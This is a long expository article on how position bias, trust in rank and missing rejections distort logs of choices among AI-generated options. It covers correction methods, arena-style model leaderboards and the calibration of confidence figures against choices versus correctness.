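An AI rarely writes exactly the same thing twice, so an analyst may never see the same fix in two places. But Hager and colleagues prove that similar options can approximately stand in for identical ones if the model predicts quality from measurable features and similar features lead to similar predictions. Matching options gets harder as the number of features grows, because two options are less likely to be similar on all of them.

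They tested this by simulating a million user sessions with data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When each query always returned its results in the same order, a model with a separate quality score for every result couldn't recover the position effect. Models that used features recovered it perfectly, but they had exactly the right form and all the relevant features.

When the researchers hid 36 of the 136 features that had determined the ranking, the estimates of the position effect became biased, and the bias grew as the order became less random. The same could easily happen with a coding assistant. Suppose it ranks fixes partly by whether they pass a set of tests, but the analyst doesn't have the test results. The fixes in first place will then be better than they look in the analyst's data, and the analyst will wrongly credit their success to their position.

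Hager and colleagues reduced this bias by giving more weight to results that appeared in unusual places, but the method didn't help when the order was completely fixed.

### What to keep in the log

A log that records only the chosen option is nearly useless for judging a model's ranking. The analyst needs the full text of every option and the order in which each person saw them. If the tool sometimes shuffles the list, the log should also record the probability of each order, because a choice from a shuffled list is much better evidence than a choice from a list in the AI's own order.

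Any "recommended" label needs its own entry in the log, because an analyst who doesn't know about it will attribute its effect to the option's quality or position.

Leaving out rejections can make a ranking look much better than it is. Suppose that of 100 people who see a list, 60 choose the first option, 10 choose another and 30 reject everything. The agreement rate is 60%, but it would appear to be 86% if the log omitted the 30 people who rejected everything.

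Edits matter for a similar reason. If a log records only clicks, someone who accepts the first draft of an email and sends it unchanged looks the same as someone who accepts it and rewrites everything but the greeting. The first person probably thought the draft was adequate, while the second may have just wanted any text to start from.

### Two theories of how people read

The first-place bonus measures the effect of position but doesn't explain it. Search researchers have more detailed models of what people do with a list, most of which derive from two classic models.

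In the position-based model, the chance that someone chooses an option is the chance that they read it multiplied by the chance that they choose it after reading it. If 40% of people read the third suggestion and half of them choose it, 20% of all people choose it. The model assumes that the chance of reading an option depends only on its position, and that the chance of choosing it after reading depends only on its content.

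The cascade model describes the early stoppers from the search experiments, who start at the top and take the first option that is good enough. They have read and rejected every option above the one they choose, and have not read any below it. The model assumes that people never skip ahead or go back to an earlier option after reading a later one.

If the AI improves its first suggestion, the cascade model predicts that fewer people will choose the third, because more will stop at the first, while the position-based model predicts no change in how many choose the third. The position-based prediction is a reasonable approximation for search, where people can click on several results, but a poor one for a list from which they pick only one option.

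The position-based model has a practical advantage over cascade-type models, though. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, point out that in cascade-type models, the chance that someone reads an option can depend on the quality of the options above it. The analyst is still trying to estimate that quality, so the estimates tend to be unstable.

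Cascade reasoning also yields only comparisons that contradict the AI's ranking, even if 80% of people choose its top option. If someone chooses the third fix, we learn that they preferred it to the first two. If they choose the first, they may not have read the others, so we can't tell how it compares with them. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that a model trained on such comparisons tends to reverse the original order unless its designers take steps to prevent this.

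### Making up for the people who stopped reading

Joachims and colleagues proposed a different method for search engines, called inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the chance that a person examines a given position. The method weights each choice by one divided by that chance, so choices from rarely examined positions count for more.

Suppose 1,000 people see a list. Everyone reads the first option, and 450 choose it. Only 40% read the third option, and 200 choose it. Counting each of those 200 choices as 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 gives 500, which is how many people would have chosen the third option if everyone had read it. The third option is therefore slightly better than the first, although fewer than half as many people chose it.

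The weighted total is right on average if three conditions hold. People must at least sometimes read each position where a good option might appear. The analyst must know how often people read each position. Those reading rates must depend only on information in the log. For instance, if confident programmers read less of the list and also have different tastes, the log must record who is confident.

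Joachims and colleagues prove that, with enough data, weighting still identifies the best ranking even if people sometimes choose a bad option or pass over a good one, as long as these mistakes are equally common in every position.

In simulations, the standard training method hardly improved with more clicks, because the extra clicks had the same bias as the old ones. With weighting, performance approached that of a model trained on relevance judgments for every result. With little data, however, weighting did worse than ignoring the bias, because a few clicks from low positions can carry a lot of weight. The researchers estimated that people using a real search engine for scientific articles examined the least-read position only about 12% as often as the first, so one click there, careless or not, counted as about eight clicks at the top.

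Capping the weights makes the results less erratic but adds some bias. This is usually a good tradeoff when data are scarce. Overestimating how often people read the low positions was also safer than underestimating it, because underestimates produce very large weights.

A ranking trained on weighted clicks from 21 days of ordinary use significantly outperformed the search engine's hand-tuned ranking in a test on live users.

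### When people trust the order

Weighting corrects for people not reading the whole list. Trust in rank is a separate problem that can make even people who read every option more likely to accept a bad one near the top. This violates the condition that mistakes be equally common in every position.

Suppose a coding assistant gets its fixes from several models and always lists model X's fix first and model Y's third. The table shows what happens if people are much more willing to accept a bad fix when it is listed first.

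| | Model X, listed first | Model Y, listed third |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes that are good | 20% | 60% |
| People who read the fix | 100% | 50% |
| Readers who choose it if it is good | 90% | 80% |
| Readers who choose it if it is bad | 50% | 10% |
| People who choose it overall | 58% | 26% |
| Estimate after inverse propensity weighting | 58% | 52% |
| Estimate after affine correction | 20% | 60% |

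Weighting narrows the gap between the models but still puts the worse one ahead. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi et al., 2020) proves that no choice of weights can solve this problem in general. Even if a model never wrote a good fix, 50% of people would choose its fix when it was listed first. The model's estimate should then be zero, but weighting can only multiply the 50% by a positive number, which never gives zero.

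Their solution is to subtract before multiplying, which mathematicians call an affine correction:

estimated quality = (choice rate − β) / α

Here β is the share of people who choose a bad option in a given position, and α is how much larger that share is for a good option. In first place, β is 50% and α is 90% − 50% = 40%, so the estimate for model X is (58% − 50%) / 40% = 20%. In third place, only half of people read the fix, so β is 5% and α is 40% − 5% = 35%. The estimate for model Y is (26% − 5%) / 35% = 60%, and both estimates are correct.

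The same formula works on single choices if a choice counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Choosing the first-place fix then adds 1.25 to model X's total, and passing over it subtracts 1.25. The subtraction makes sense because a pass is informative when people usually accept whatever comes first.

Estimating α and β is difficult. If the AI's favourite always comes first, β for that position is the overreliance rate. So a company can't judge its ranking from its logs unless it also knows how often people accept the AI's bad suggestions, which the logs don't show.

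Agarwal and colleagues, who published the first mathematical model of trust in rank, note that even randomly shuffling the lists can't reveal their model's parameters. Shuffling gives only one number for each position, the average choice rate, but the analyst has two unknowns.

They instead started with rough values for the position effects, used them to estimate which search results were relevant, then used those estimates to improve the position effects, and repeated the process until the estimates stabilized. In logs from Gmail and Google Drive searches, most errors came from people accepting irrelevant results near the top. People seldom misjudged relevant results, even lower down. Correcting for these errors produced better rankings in live tests than correcting for unread results alone.

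This is good evidence that the correction is useful, but the method has to predict relevance from features of the results. If those features leave out something important, the estimates of trust could be wrong in the same way as the estimates of position effects in Hager and colleagues' simulations.

A more direct approach is to measure α and β using options of known quality. A company could take bugs it has already solved, rank a good fix first for some programmers and a bad fix first for others, and count how often each group accepts the first option. The acceptance rate for bad fixes is β, and the acceptance rate for good fixes minus β is α. A few hundred such cases might help explain the logs more than another million ordinary choices would, although programmers may object when they learn that some of the bugs were tests.

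### Random swaps and lucky accidents

People who distrust the assumptions behind a statistical model can run an experiment instead. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on the scientific search engine with one from a random position among the first 21. If people click on a result 40% of the time when it stays at the top and 10% when it moves to fifth place, the position-based model implies that they read the fifth position a quarter as often as the first.

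Swaps like these make the list worse for some users, so companies don't like them. Swapping AI-generated options may do less harm, especially if the tool doesn't claim to rank them. If three drafts are about equally good, showing the second one first does users little harm.

Companies may also have run such experiments by accident. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that search engines often have several ranking systems, because the company is comparing them or has replaced one with another. Different systems put the same result in different positions. If the company assigns searches to systems at random, some results have in effect been swapped at random.

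The researchers checked their estimates against deliberate swaps on two search engines. The first was for arXiv, a large archive of research papers, where they collected about 53,000 searches. Three ranking systems were similar in quality but ordered documents very differently, with only 7% of documents having the same rank in all three. The estimates were close to those from the swap experiment and more precise for the same number of searches.

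Google Drive was a harder test, since its two systems produced identical top-five lists for 75% of searches. The estimates were still close to those from deliberate swaps, while raw click rates, which don't adjust for differences in relevance, were far off.

This method suits AI-generated options because it doesn't require the same search to happen twice. A coding assistant could write three fixes, rank them by two rules, and pick one rule at random to decide what the programmer sees. Every fix could be new, as long as the log records where each rule ranked it.

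Replacing one AI model with another isn't the same as changing the ranking rule, because the new model writes different options. If the company switches ranking rules in March, the people using the tool in April may differ from those who used it in February. The method then counts any difference in their behaviour as an effect of position.

### Asking another AI

A third approach leaves the order of results unchanged. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), who work for the travel activities website Viator, asked a language model to score each search result's relevance, then compared results that had the same score but different positions.

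The researchers took 8,439 searches from the site's logs and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each result from 0 to 100. If people clicked on 20% of the results with a score of 80 in first place and 5% of those in fourth, the researchers would estimate that people examine the fourth position a quarter as often as the first. They averaged these ratios over all the scores.

The method assumes that everyone examines the first result, which mostly sets the scale. It also assumes that a result's position is unrelated to its relevance once we know its score, which is much harder to believe. Viator's ranking might use information about bookings or prices that the language model didn't see, in which case the top results would be more relevant than we would infer from their scores.

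Petrov and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating the analysis for results with excellent, good and fair scores. The three curves were nearly identical. That is somewhat encouraging, but the curves would also match if the top results were better than their scores by a similar proportion in each group. Comparing the estimates with a few thousand random swaps would be a stronger test.

The estimates captured some details that a simple formula would miss. Viator shows results in a grid, and in the second row, people were about 10% more likely to examine the fourth result than the third, perhaps because it stands out at the edge of the screen. A ranking trained with these estimates matched Viator's existing one on a standard measure and did about 2% better on a version of that measure that gave more weight to bookings from low positions. The researchers had not yet tested it on live users.

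For AI-generated options, the judge and the ranker may be similar models that make similar errors. If both overrate long answers, these will tend to come first and get high scores, but people will like them less than the scores imply. The analyst might then conclude that first place has little effect, when it was offsetting the lower quality of the options there.

The judge can have a position bias too. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, asked ten models to choose among several answers in varying orders. Claude 3 Opus tended to choose the last answer, and the smaller Llama 3 model the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no such preference with two answers but favoured the last ones with three or five. Newer models may behave differently. Petrov and colleagues avoided the problem by having their judge score one result at a time, a sensible precaution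 with any model.

All three approaches produce one number for each position. If people trust the ranking, that number combines the effect of trust with the effect of not reading, and using it as a weight will not remove all of the bias.

### Hiding the ranking

The simplest way to stop people from deferring to a ranking is to hide it. If they choose from an unlabelled, randomly ordered list, an analyst can check afterwards how often they picked the option that the AI ranked first.

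*Reach Into The CHOIR* (Wigler and Tsfasman, 2026) reports a small comparison in which nine language models produced long lists of answers to open-ended questions, such as a request for a tip on managing a team. Two groups of AI evaluators then ranked the answers without knowing where they came from. One group's instructions included detailed personality profiles, and the other's had none.

Twenty-five people recruited online then chose their favourite answer to each of 12 of the questions, without knowing the source of any answer. Of their 300 choices, 112 (37.3%) matched the top answer of the group with personality profiles, and 85 (28.3%) matched the top answer of the group without them. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

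Both figures need a baseline. Wigler and Tsfasman report that two people choosing at random would agree 29% of the time, which suggests that a random guess would match a given answer about as often. By that standard, the evaluators without profiles did no better than chance at predicting what people would like, and those with profiles did about eight points better.

A low agreement rate doesn't show that a ranking is bad when people's tastes vary as much as they did here. Two participants chose the same answer 38% of the time, so the better AI group predicted a participant's choice about as well as another participant would have. Even always picking the most popular answer to each question would have matched only 51% of the choices.

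The whole difference between the two groups comes from the seven questions on which they had different favourites. On those questions, people matched the group with profiles 32.6% of the time and the other group 17.1%. With so few questions, a different seven might have favoured the other group. The significance test doesn't address this, because it accounts for variation between people but not between questions. Wigler and Tsfasman treat the result only as a rough indication.

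Still, the ranking was hidden, so nobody chose an answer because an AI had ranked it first. In that respect, the 37.3% figure is better evidence about a ranking than the coding assistant's 80%, but it is evidence about what people like. If the questions had right answers, and the people and the AI shared the same misconceptions, hiding the ranking would not have revealed the errors.

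## What do side-by-side choices reveal about competing models?

Public leaderboards for AI models rely on choices like those in Wigler and Tsfasman's experiment, where people picked an answer without knowing its source. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a website created in 2023. Anyone can enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into strength scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. According to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the site has enormous influence on the media, the AI industry and academia.

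Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a brand. Placing the answers at random gives each model the left position about half the time, so a tendency to pick the answer on the left favors no model on average, though it still affects individual votes. Random placement doesn't correct for a preference for long answers, the absence of people who don't vote, or companies publishing only their best scores.

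### The top completion

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of vote into programmers' ordinary work. Its free code-editor extension shows two completions of the code a programmer is writing, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. Programmers can also ignore both and keep typing. The extension waits until both models have finished, puts the completions in random order, and counts an acceptance as a vote. In three months it collected 11,604 votes on ten models from 1,642 users.

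Chi and colleagues report in an appendix that users chose the top completion 86% of the time. In the main text, they take the median voting time of seven seconds as a sign that users considered both completions. The appendix makes this less convincing. The median was six seconds for people who chose the top completion and nine for people who chose the bottom one. Six seconds is too long for a reflex, but a programmer could spend it reading only the top completion. People who chose the bottom one took longer when the two completions were similar, as we'd expect if they were comparing them, but there was no such trend among people who chose the top one.

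The analysts in the farm trial also happened to side with their agent 86% of the time, and the same arithmetic applies here. If everyone who voted would still have voted with the completions swapped, at least 72% of the votes would have gone to whichever completion was on top.

But some programmers may have read only the top completion, accepted it if it was good enough, and otherwise kept typing. Suppose they would accept model A's completion 6% of the time when it's on top, and model B's 4% of the time. Model A will then get 60% of their votes, although none of them compared the two models. So the ranking can still contain information about quality even if most people ignored the bottom completion, but it would show which model's code people accept more often rather than which of two completions they prefer.

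Random placement keeps the better model ahead on average but shrinks its lead. Suppose the top position adds a fixed bonus in log-odds, large enough that the top completion wins 86% of the time when the models are equal. A model that would win 60% of votes without this bonus will win about 90% when it's on top and 20% when it's below, or 55% overall. Its lead over an even split has halved, so detecting it takes about four times as many votes. Chi and colleagues recorded each completion's position but left it out of the model behind their ranking. Including it would probably have shown the differences more clearly.

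Longer completions won more often. Adjusting for length and speed switched the order of some mid-ranked models but didn't change the broad tiers.

The ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding, and of 0.10 or less with most of the static benchmarks, which are fixed, automatically marked problem sets. (A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.) Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to their more realistic tasks. That's plausible, since programmers brought their own unfinished files in 103 programming languages, while many benchmarks resemble coding competitions or interview questions. But with only ten models, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9, and one for a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. The two figures could easily reflect the same underlying correlation.

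### Pairs without a vote

Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, or one vote for roughly every 390 suggestions (every 190 pairs if the total counts each completion separately). Programmers probably never looked at many of the suggestions, because the extension generates completions automatically after half a second and people often keep typing.

The missing votes would do little harm if they were missing at random. Suppose instead that programmers vote on 10% of pairs for easy tasks, where model A wins 60% of the time, and on 1% of pairs for hard tasks, where model B wins 80% of the time. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, model A gets 62 of the 110 votes, or 56%. If programmers had voted on every pair, model A would have won only 40% of the time. Collecting more votes at the same rates wouldn't reveal the mistake.

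Win rates in Copilot Arena depended on the task. They shifted most between website or server work and algorithm work, and very little between programming languages. The overall results could therefore have been skewed if people voted more readily on one kind of task than another, but nobody knows whether they did.

The longer programmers had to wait, the less likely they were to vote by accepting either completion, so Chi and colleagues showed fast pairs more often and cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. Because the two completions appear together, a slow model delays its opponent as much as itself and doesn't lose votes to it by being slow. A model that wrote excellent code after ten seconds might therefore score well on the leaderboard while being of little use for completing code.

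Ignoring both completions is also the only way to reject them, but the ranking doesn't count these rejections, so two models that are both useless 99% of the time can have the same relative scores as two that are both useful most of the time.

### Charts and correctness

In Sun, Huang and colleagues' *DSArena* (2026), people compare whole data analyses, which take much longer to read than the few seconds needed for a code completion. The PDF reports alone average 13 pages. Users upload their own data and a question, and two models analyse the data independently. The platform hides the models' names and assigns the results to positions A and B at random. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons.

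When users gave reasons for their votes, they most often said that the winner was more complete (61%), was more accurate (48%) or had better charts (32%). Reports with more figures and tables won more often even after Sun and colleagues adjusted for which models wrote them and for other features, such as length. If two reports were otherwise equal, the one with more figures by a typical margin would win about 63% of the time.

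Analyses that took longer also did better, but missing votes may exaggerate this. Users could stop a slow run once the other analysis had finished, and four fifths of such stops came within ten minutes. The comparison may then never be completed, so the slow model doesn't necessarily lose a vote.

Sun and colleagues then gave 500 of the pairs to three AI judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each judge's choice matched the human vote about two thirds of the time. The table shows how often people and the judges chose the report with each feature.

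| Feature of the report | People chose it | AI judges chose it (average) |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More use of tools | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |

The results for these 500 pairs differ from those for all 2,038 votes, where the report with more pages won only 50.4% of the time and the one with more figures won 57.2%. A random sample would hardly ever differ this much, so either the 500 pairs are unrepresentative or the researchers counted something differently. The differences between people and judges might be smaller in other pairs.

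The most worrying result comes from 37 pairs in which one report had better figures and the AI judges considered the other more correct. People chose the report considered more correct in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%. This is weak evidence that people fall for attractive charts, because 15 out of 37 is consistent with chance. The judges' higher percentages are also unsurprising, since they were voting for reports they considered more correct, and nobody established independently which reports were right.

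Still, the judges sometimes had substantive reasons. In one analysis of survival times, the user preferred the report with stronger charts. Two judges favoured the other because it dealt properly with people whose final survival time was unknown (censoring) and didn't treat a lack of statistical significance as proof that two groups were equivalent. These are real statistical issues that a user without much training could easily miss. But the user may have known things about the data or the purpose of the analysis that the judges didn't.

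### Developers and AI judges

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for code in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They had 13 AI judges predict which of two outputs a developer had chosen, using about 500 examples each of completions, edits and chat answers. The completions came from Copilot Arena, and the researchers kept only votes for the bottom completion, because people who chose the top one might never have looked at the other. This is a sensible way to find votes that involved a comparison, but it also selects for unusual cases, since programmers may look further mainly when the top completion has something wrong with it.

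Many of the judges had a strong position bias themselves, changing their choice when the researchers swapped the two outputs. In the cases where its choice stayed the same, the best judge agreed with the developer 68% of the time for completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges were older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may do better.

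However, the developers' choices weren't easy for other people to predict either. On 30 examples of each kind, the majority choice of human annotators matched the original developer's 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits. To agree with every developer, a judge would therefore need to match some preferences that other programmers don't share.

The researchers also examined which qualities were associated with being chosen. For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code did what the context required, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. This resembles DSArena's split between correctness and presentation, and it has the same weakness, because an AI model decided which completion was better in each respect. Clarity also isn't superficial in code. Mittal and colleagues suggest that developers may be thinking of their team's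 conventions, which the judges can't see.

### Letting people run the code

If voters can't tell which program works by reading the code, they could run both. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, which runs each model's program in an isolated environment and shows the results side by side after both have finished. Users can click through a website, play a game or change the code before they vote. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. It was hard to tell from the code which was better, but running both programs showed that one produced a working grid of pictures and the other fell short.

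The platform recorded over 14,000 conversations with ten models in five months. For the ranking, Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had been run. Users could also vote that both answers were bad, whereas Copilot Arena's users could only express this by continuing to type. But the ranking counts a "both bad" vote as a tie, so two broken programs affect it the same way as two equally good ones.

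Running the code should help people judge it, and Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged programs they hadn't run. Their own evidence is less direct because it comes from AI judges. Most judges agreed with the human votes more often when they received the results of running the code. For example, agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8% for GPT-4o, which could also choose a tie. One model's agreement fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

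Better agreement doesn't prove that the votes were right. The human voters had seen the finished page, so a judge who also sees it can more easily guess what they liked, even if that was the colour scheme. Researchers could test whether running code improves people's judgment by planting known faults in some of the programs, letting only half of the voters run them, and counting how often each group chose the faulty program. The result would depend largely on the fault, because running a website will expose a broken button but probably not a password stored without encryption.

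### Predicting a choice without reading the code

Most coding assistants show one suggestion at a time, so the programmer can only accept or reject it. Companies have far more records of these decisions than of votes between two models. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 such decisions by 113 developers at a large technology company, looking for features that distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones.

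A developer's own record was one of the best predictors of whether they would accept a suggestion. People who had accepted many suggestions in the previous week tended to accept the next one, and so did people on projects with high acceptance rates. Developers were also more likely to accept a suggestion if they usually had longer breaks between suggestions or were using an older version of the editor. Neither the suggestion's length nor its similarity to the code above it made a significant difference.

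Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network on 12 of these features, and it predicted 97.3% of decisions correctly in later data. Always predicting a rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, because developers accepted only about 10% of suggestions. But the network also got 92.2% right on a set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where always predicting a rejection would score 50%.

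The network predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion without any information about the suggestion itself. Developers accepted 86% of the suggestions it predicted they would accept and about 1% of those it predicted they would reject. The circumstances in which a suggestion appeared were therefore sometimes enough to predict the developer's choice.

This doesn't show that the developers were careless. The editor's version was the most useful feature for predicting their choices, and the company says that newer versions tended to come with newer AI models. If one model wrote much better code than another, careful developers would accept more of its suggestions, and the version alone would predict many of their choices. Someone doing routine work may also get good suggestions all week, and others may press Tab out of habit. We can't tell which explanation is right because the records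 don't include whether the accepted code worked. Developers may also accept a flawed suggestion because fixing it is quicker than writing from scratch, or reject a correct one because it interrupts them.

The researchers' conclusion that developers are willing to wait for quality also goes too far. Developers whose suggestions took longer to generate on average accepted more of them, but how long an individual suggestion took made no significant difference. In Copilot Arena, which measured the wait for each pair of suggestions, people accepted less often when they waited longer.

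Jiang and colleagues propose using their network to hide suggestions that developers would probably reject. That could spare developers many interruptions, but it would also raise the acceptance rate from about 10% to 86% without improving the AI's code. Anyone comparing two assistants by their acceptance rates would need to know which suggestions each had hidden, as would anyone [training a model on acceptances].

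### Twenty-seven private entries

A leaderboard can mislead even if every voter compares the answers carefully, because companies may be able to choose which scores the public sees. Singh and colleagues examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that the platform let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

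The highest of many scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so choosing the best scorer would have brought some real improvement too. Votes cast after the release should gradually correct the inflated score, but only if the version on the leaderboard is the one people can use, which Singh and colleagues say the platform didn't guarantee.

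Some companies also received far more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together got 30%. The data can help a company rank higher on the leaderboard. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test made from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have become better in general, or just better at what Arena's users ask for and like.

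The platform had also quietly removed 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as removed. Removals can make the remaining scores less reliable, because a model removed a year ago was scored against different opponents and on different requests.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They acknowledge this, and say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. They had raised the matter with the organisers in November 2024. The following month, the platform promised consistent sampling across models in a published policy, but Singh and colleagues say they continued to see disparities. They also accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before release.

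Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the estimates, but it doesn't affect the argument about picking the best of 27 scores. They recommend a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. If the platform published every score, readers could see that a company's top entry was the best of 27 and discount it.

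## Can people's choices be used to calibrate a model's confidence?

AI tools often show a confidence figure beside an option, such as "90% likely". To check whether these figures are accurate, a company needs data to compare them with, and logged choices are usually the cheapest it has. But logged choices show how often people pick an option, while a reader probably takes "90% likely" to mean the chance that the option is right.

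### Right or chosen

A model's confidence in a diagnosis should match the probability that the diagnosis is right. The number of doctors who pick pneumonia from the list doesn't change whether the patient has it. If the screen shows 92% and the AI is right 80% of the time, a doctor might skip a test that a 20% chance of error would have justified.

When the choice is a matter of taste, the probability that someone will choose an option is a better target for the model's confidence. If an app drafts three birthday messages, the right one is the one the user wants to send. The app should still correct the raw choice rates for the effects of each draft's position and the AI's recommendation before using them.

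Many tasks involve both correctness and preference. A legal memo can misstate the law, or be correct but written in a style the client hates. One percentage can't cover both problems, so a tool meant to predict both should show two.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it turns out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

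expected calibration error = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the hundred cases, the AI's favoured option was right 80 times and people chose it 92 times. Suppose the AI stated 90% confidence in 60 of those cases and 70% in the other 40.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Favoured option right | Favoured option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 57 (95%) |
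| 70% | 40 | 29 (72.5%) | 35 (87.5%) |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 4 percentage points. If the analyst counts every chosen option as right, the calculated error rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 17.5, or 10 points, and the model appears underconfident in both rows, even though it was overconfident in the first.

A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence figure useful. A model that stated 80% confidence in each of a hundred cases, and was right in 80 of them, would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use that figure to decide which cases to check.

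A low overall calibration error can also hide overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that gives a probability to each option on a list the user supplies. Its overall error was about 7 points across 1,065 questions. On questions with twelve options, its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 72%, while on questions with three to five options, its confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 69%. Anyone who shows people lists of different lengths should probably measure calibration separately for each length.

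### Adjusting the figure

Two standard methods adjust a model's confidence without retraining the model. Platt scaling is for yes-or-no predictions. It starts from the model's score z, which is the log-odds of its stated confidence (2.20 for a confidence of 90%), and applies this formula:

adjusted confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The analyst chooses the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Changing a spreads the confidence figures out or squeezes them together, and changing b moves them all up or down.

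Temperature scaling also works for longer lists. It divides every option's score by one number, T, before turning the scores into probabilities:

probability of option k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the model less confident. With two options and a T of 2, for example, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%. The order of the options stays the same, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so the top answer's accuracy can't change. For yes-or-no predictions, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with b set to zero.

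Guo and colleagues needed such methods because the image and text classifiers they tested were mostly overconfident. They suggest that once a large network has learned to classify nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related problem in chatbots, which were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. They gave some wrong answers close to 0% confidence when the answers came from the user and up to 60% when they came from the model. An AI's confidence in its favoured option may therefore need correcting before anyone chooses from the list.

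Both methods will fit any outcome that the analyst feeds in. Here is what Platt scaling does to the hundred cases:

| Version of the model | Confidence in the 60 cases | Confidence in the 40 cases | Average | True calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 82% | 4 points |
| Fitted to right answers | 85% | 72.5% | 80% | 0 points |
| Fitted to choices | 95% | 87.5% | 92% | 12 points |

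Fitting a model's confidence to people's choices triples its true calibration error. A company that measured calibration against those choices would see the measured error fall from 10 points to zero and might think it had solved the problem.

The average confidence is 92% because Platt scaling makes it equal to the share of positive outcomes in the data used for fitting. If those outcomes are choices, the average will equal the agreement rate, however accurate the AI is.

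The damage extends beyond what users see. If the company let the AI act without human review whenever its confidence was at least 95%, it would expect about three mistakes in the 60 qualifying cases but would get nine.

### What people do with a confidence figure

If people defer more to an AI that looks more confident, repeatedly fitting its confidence to their choices could make it increasingly overconfident. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people choose its favoured option 92% of the time when the screen shows 80% confidence. Suppose also that agreement rises by one point for every four points added to the displayed figure. Fitting the model to people's choices would raise the figure to 92%, which would raise agreement to 95%. Fitting it again would raise the figure to 95% and agreement to 95.75%. Both numbers would eventually settle at 96%, although the AI would still be right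 80% of the time.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how an AI's displayed confidence affects people. They asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photo showed, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. The overconfident display was ten points too high, close to the 12 points in the hundred cases.

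People who saw the overconfident figures adopted the AI's advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw accurate ones. They also scored higher on the researchers' measure of misuse, which concerns adopting wrong advice (41%, compared with 28%). The AI improved their accuracy by 7 points, compared with 12 for the other group. Only 26% of the people shown overconfident figures realised that the AI was overconfident. Figures that were too low also did harm, because people rejected more good advice.

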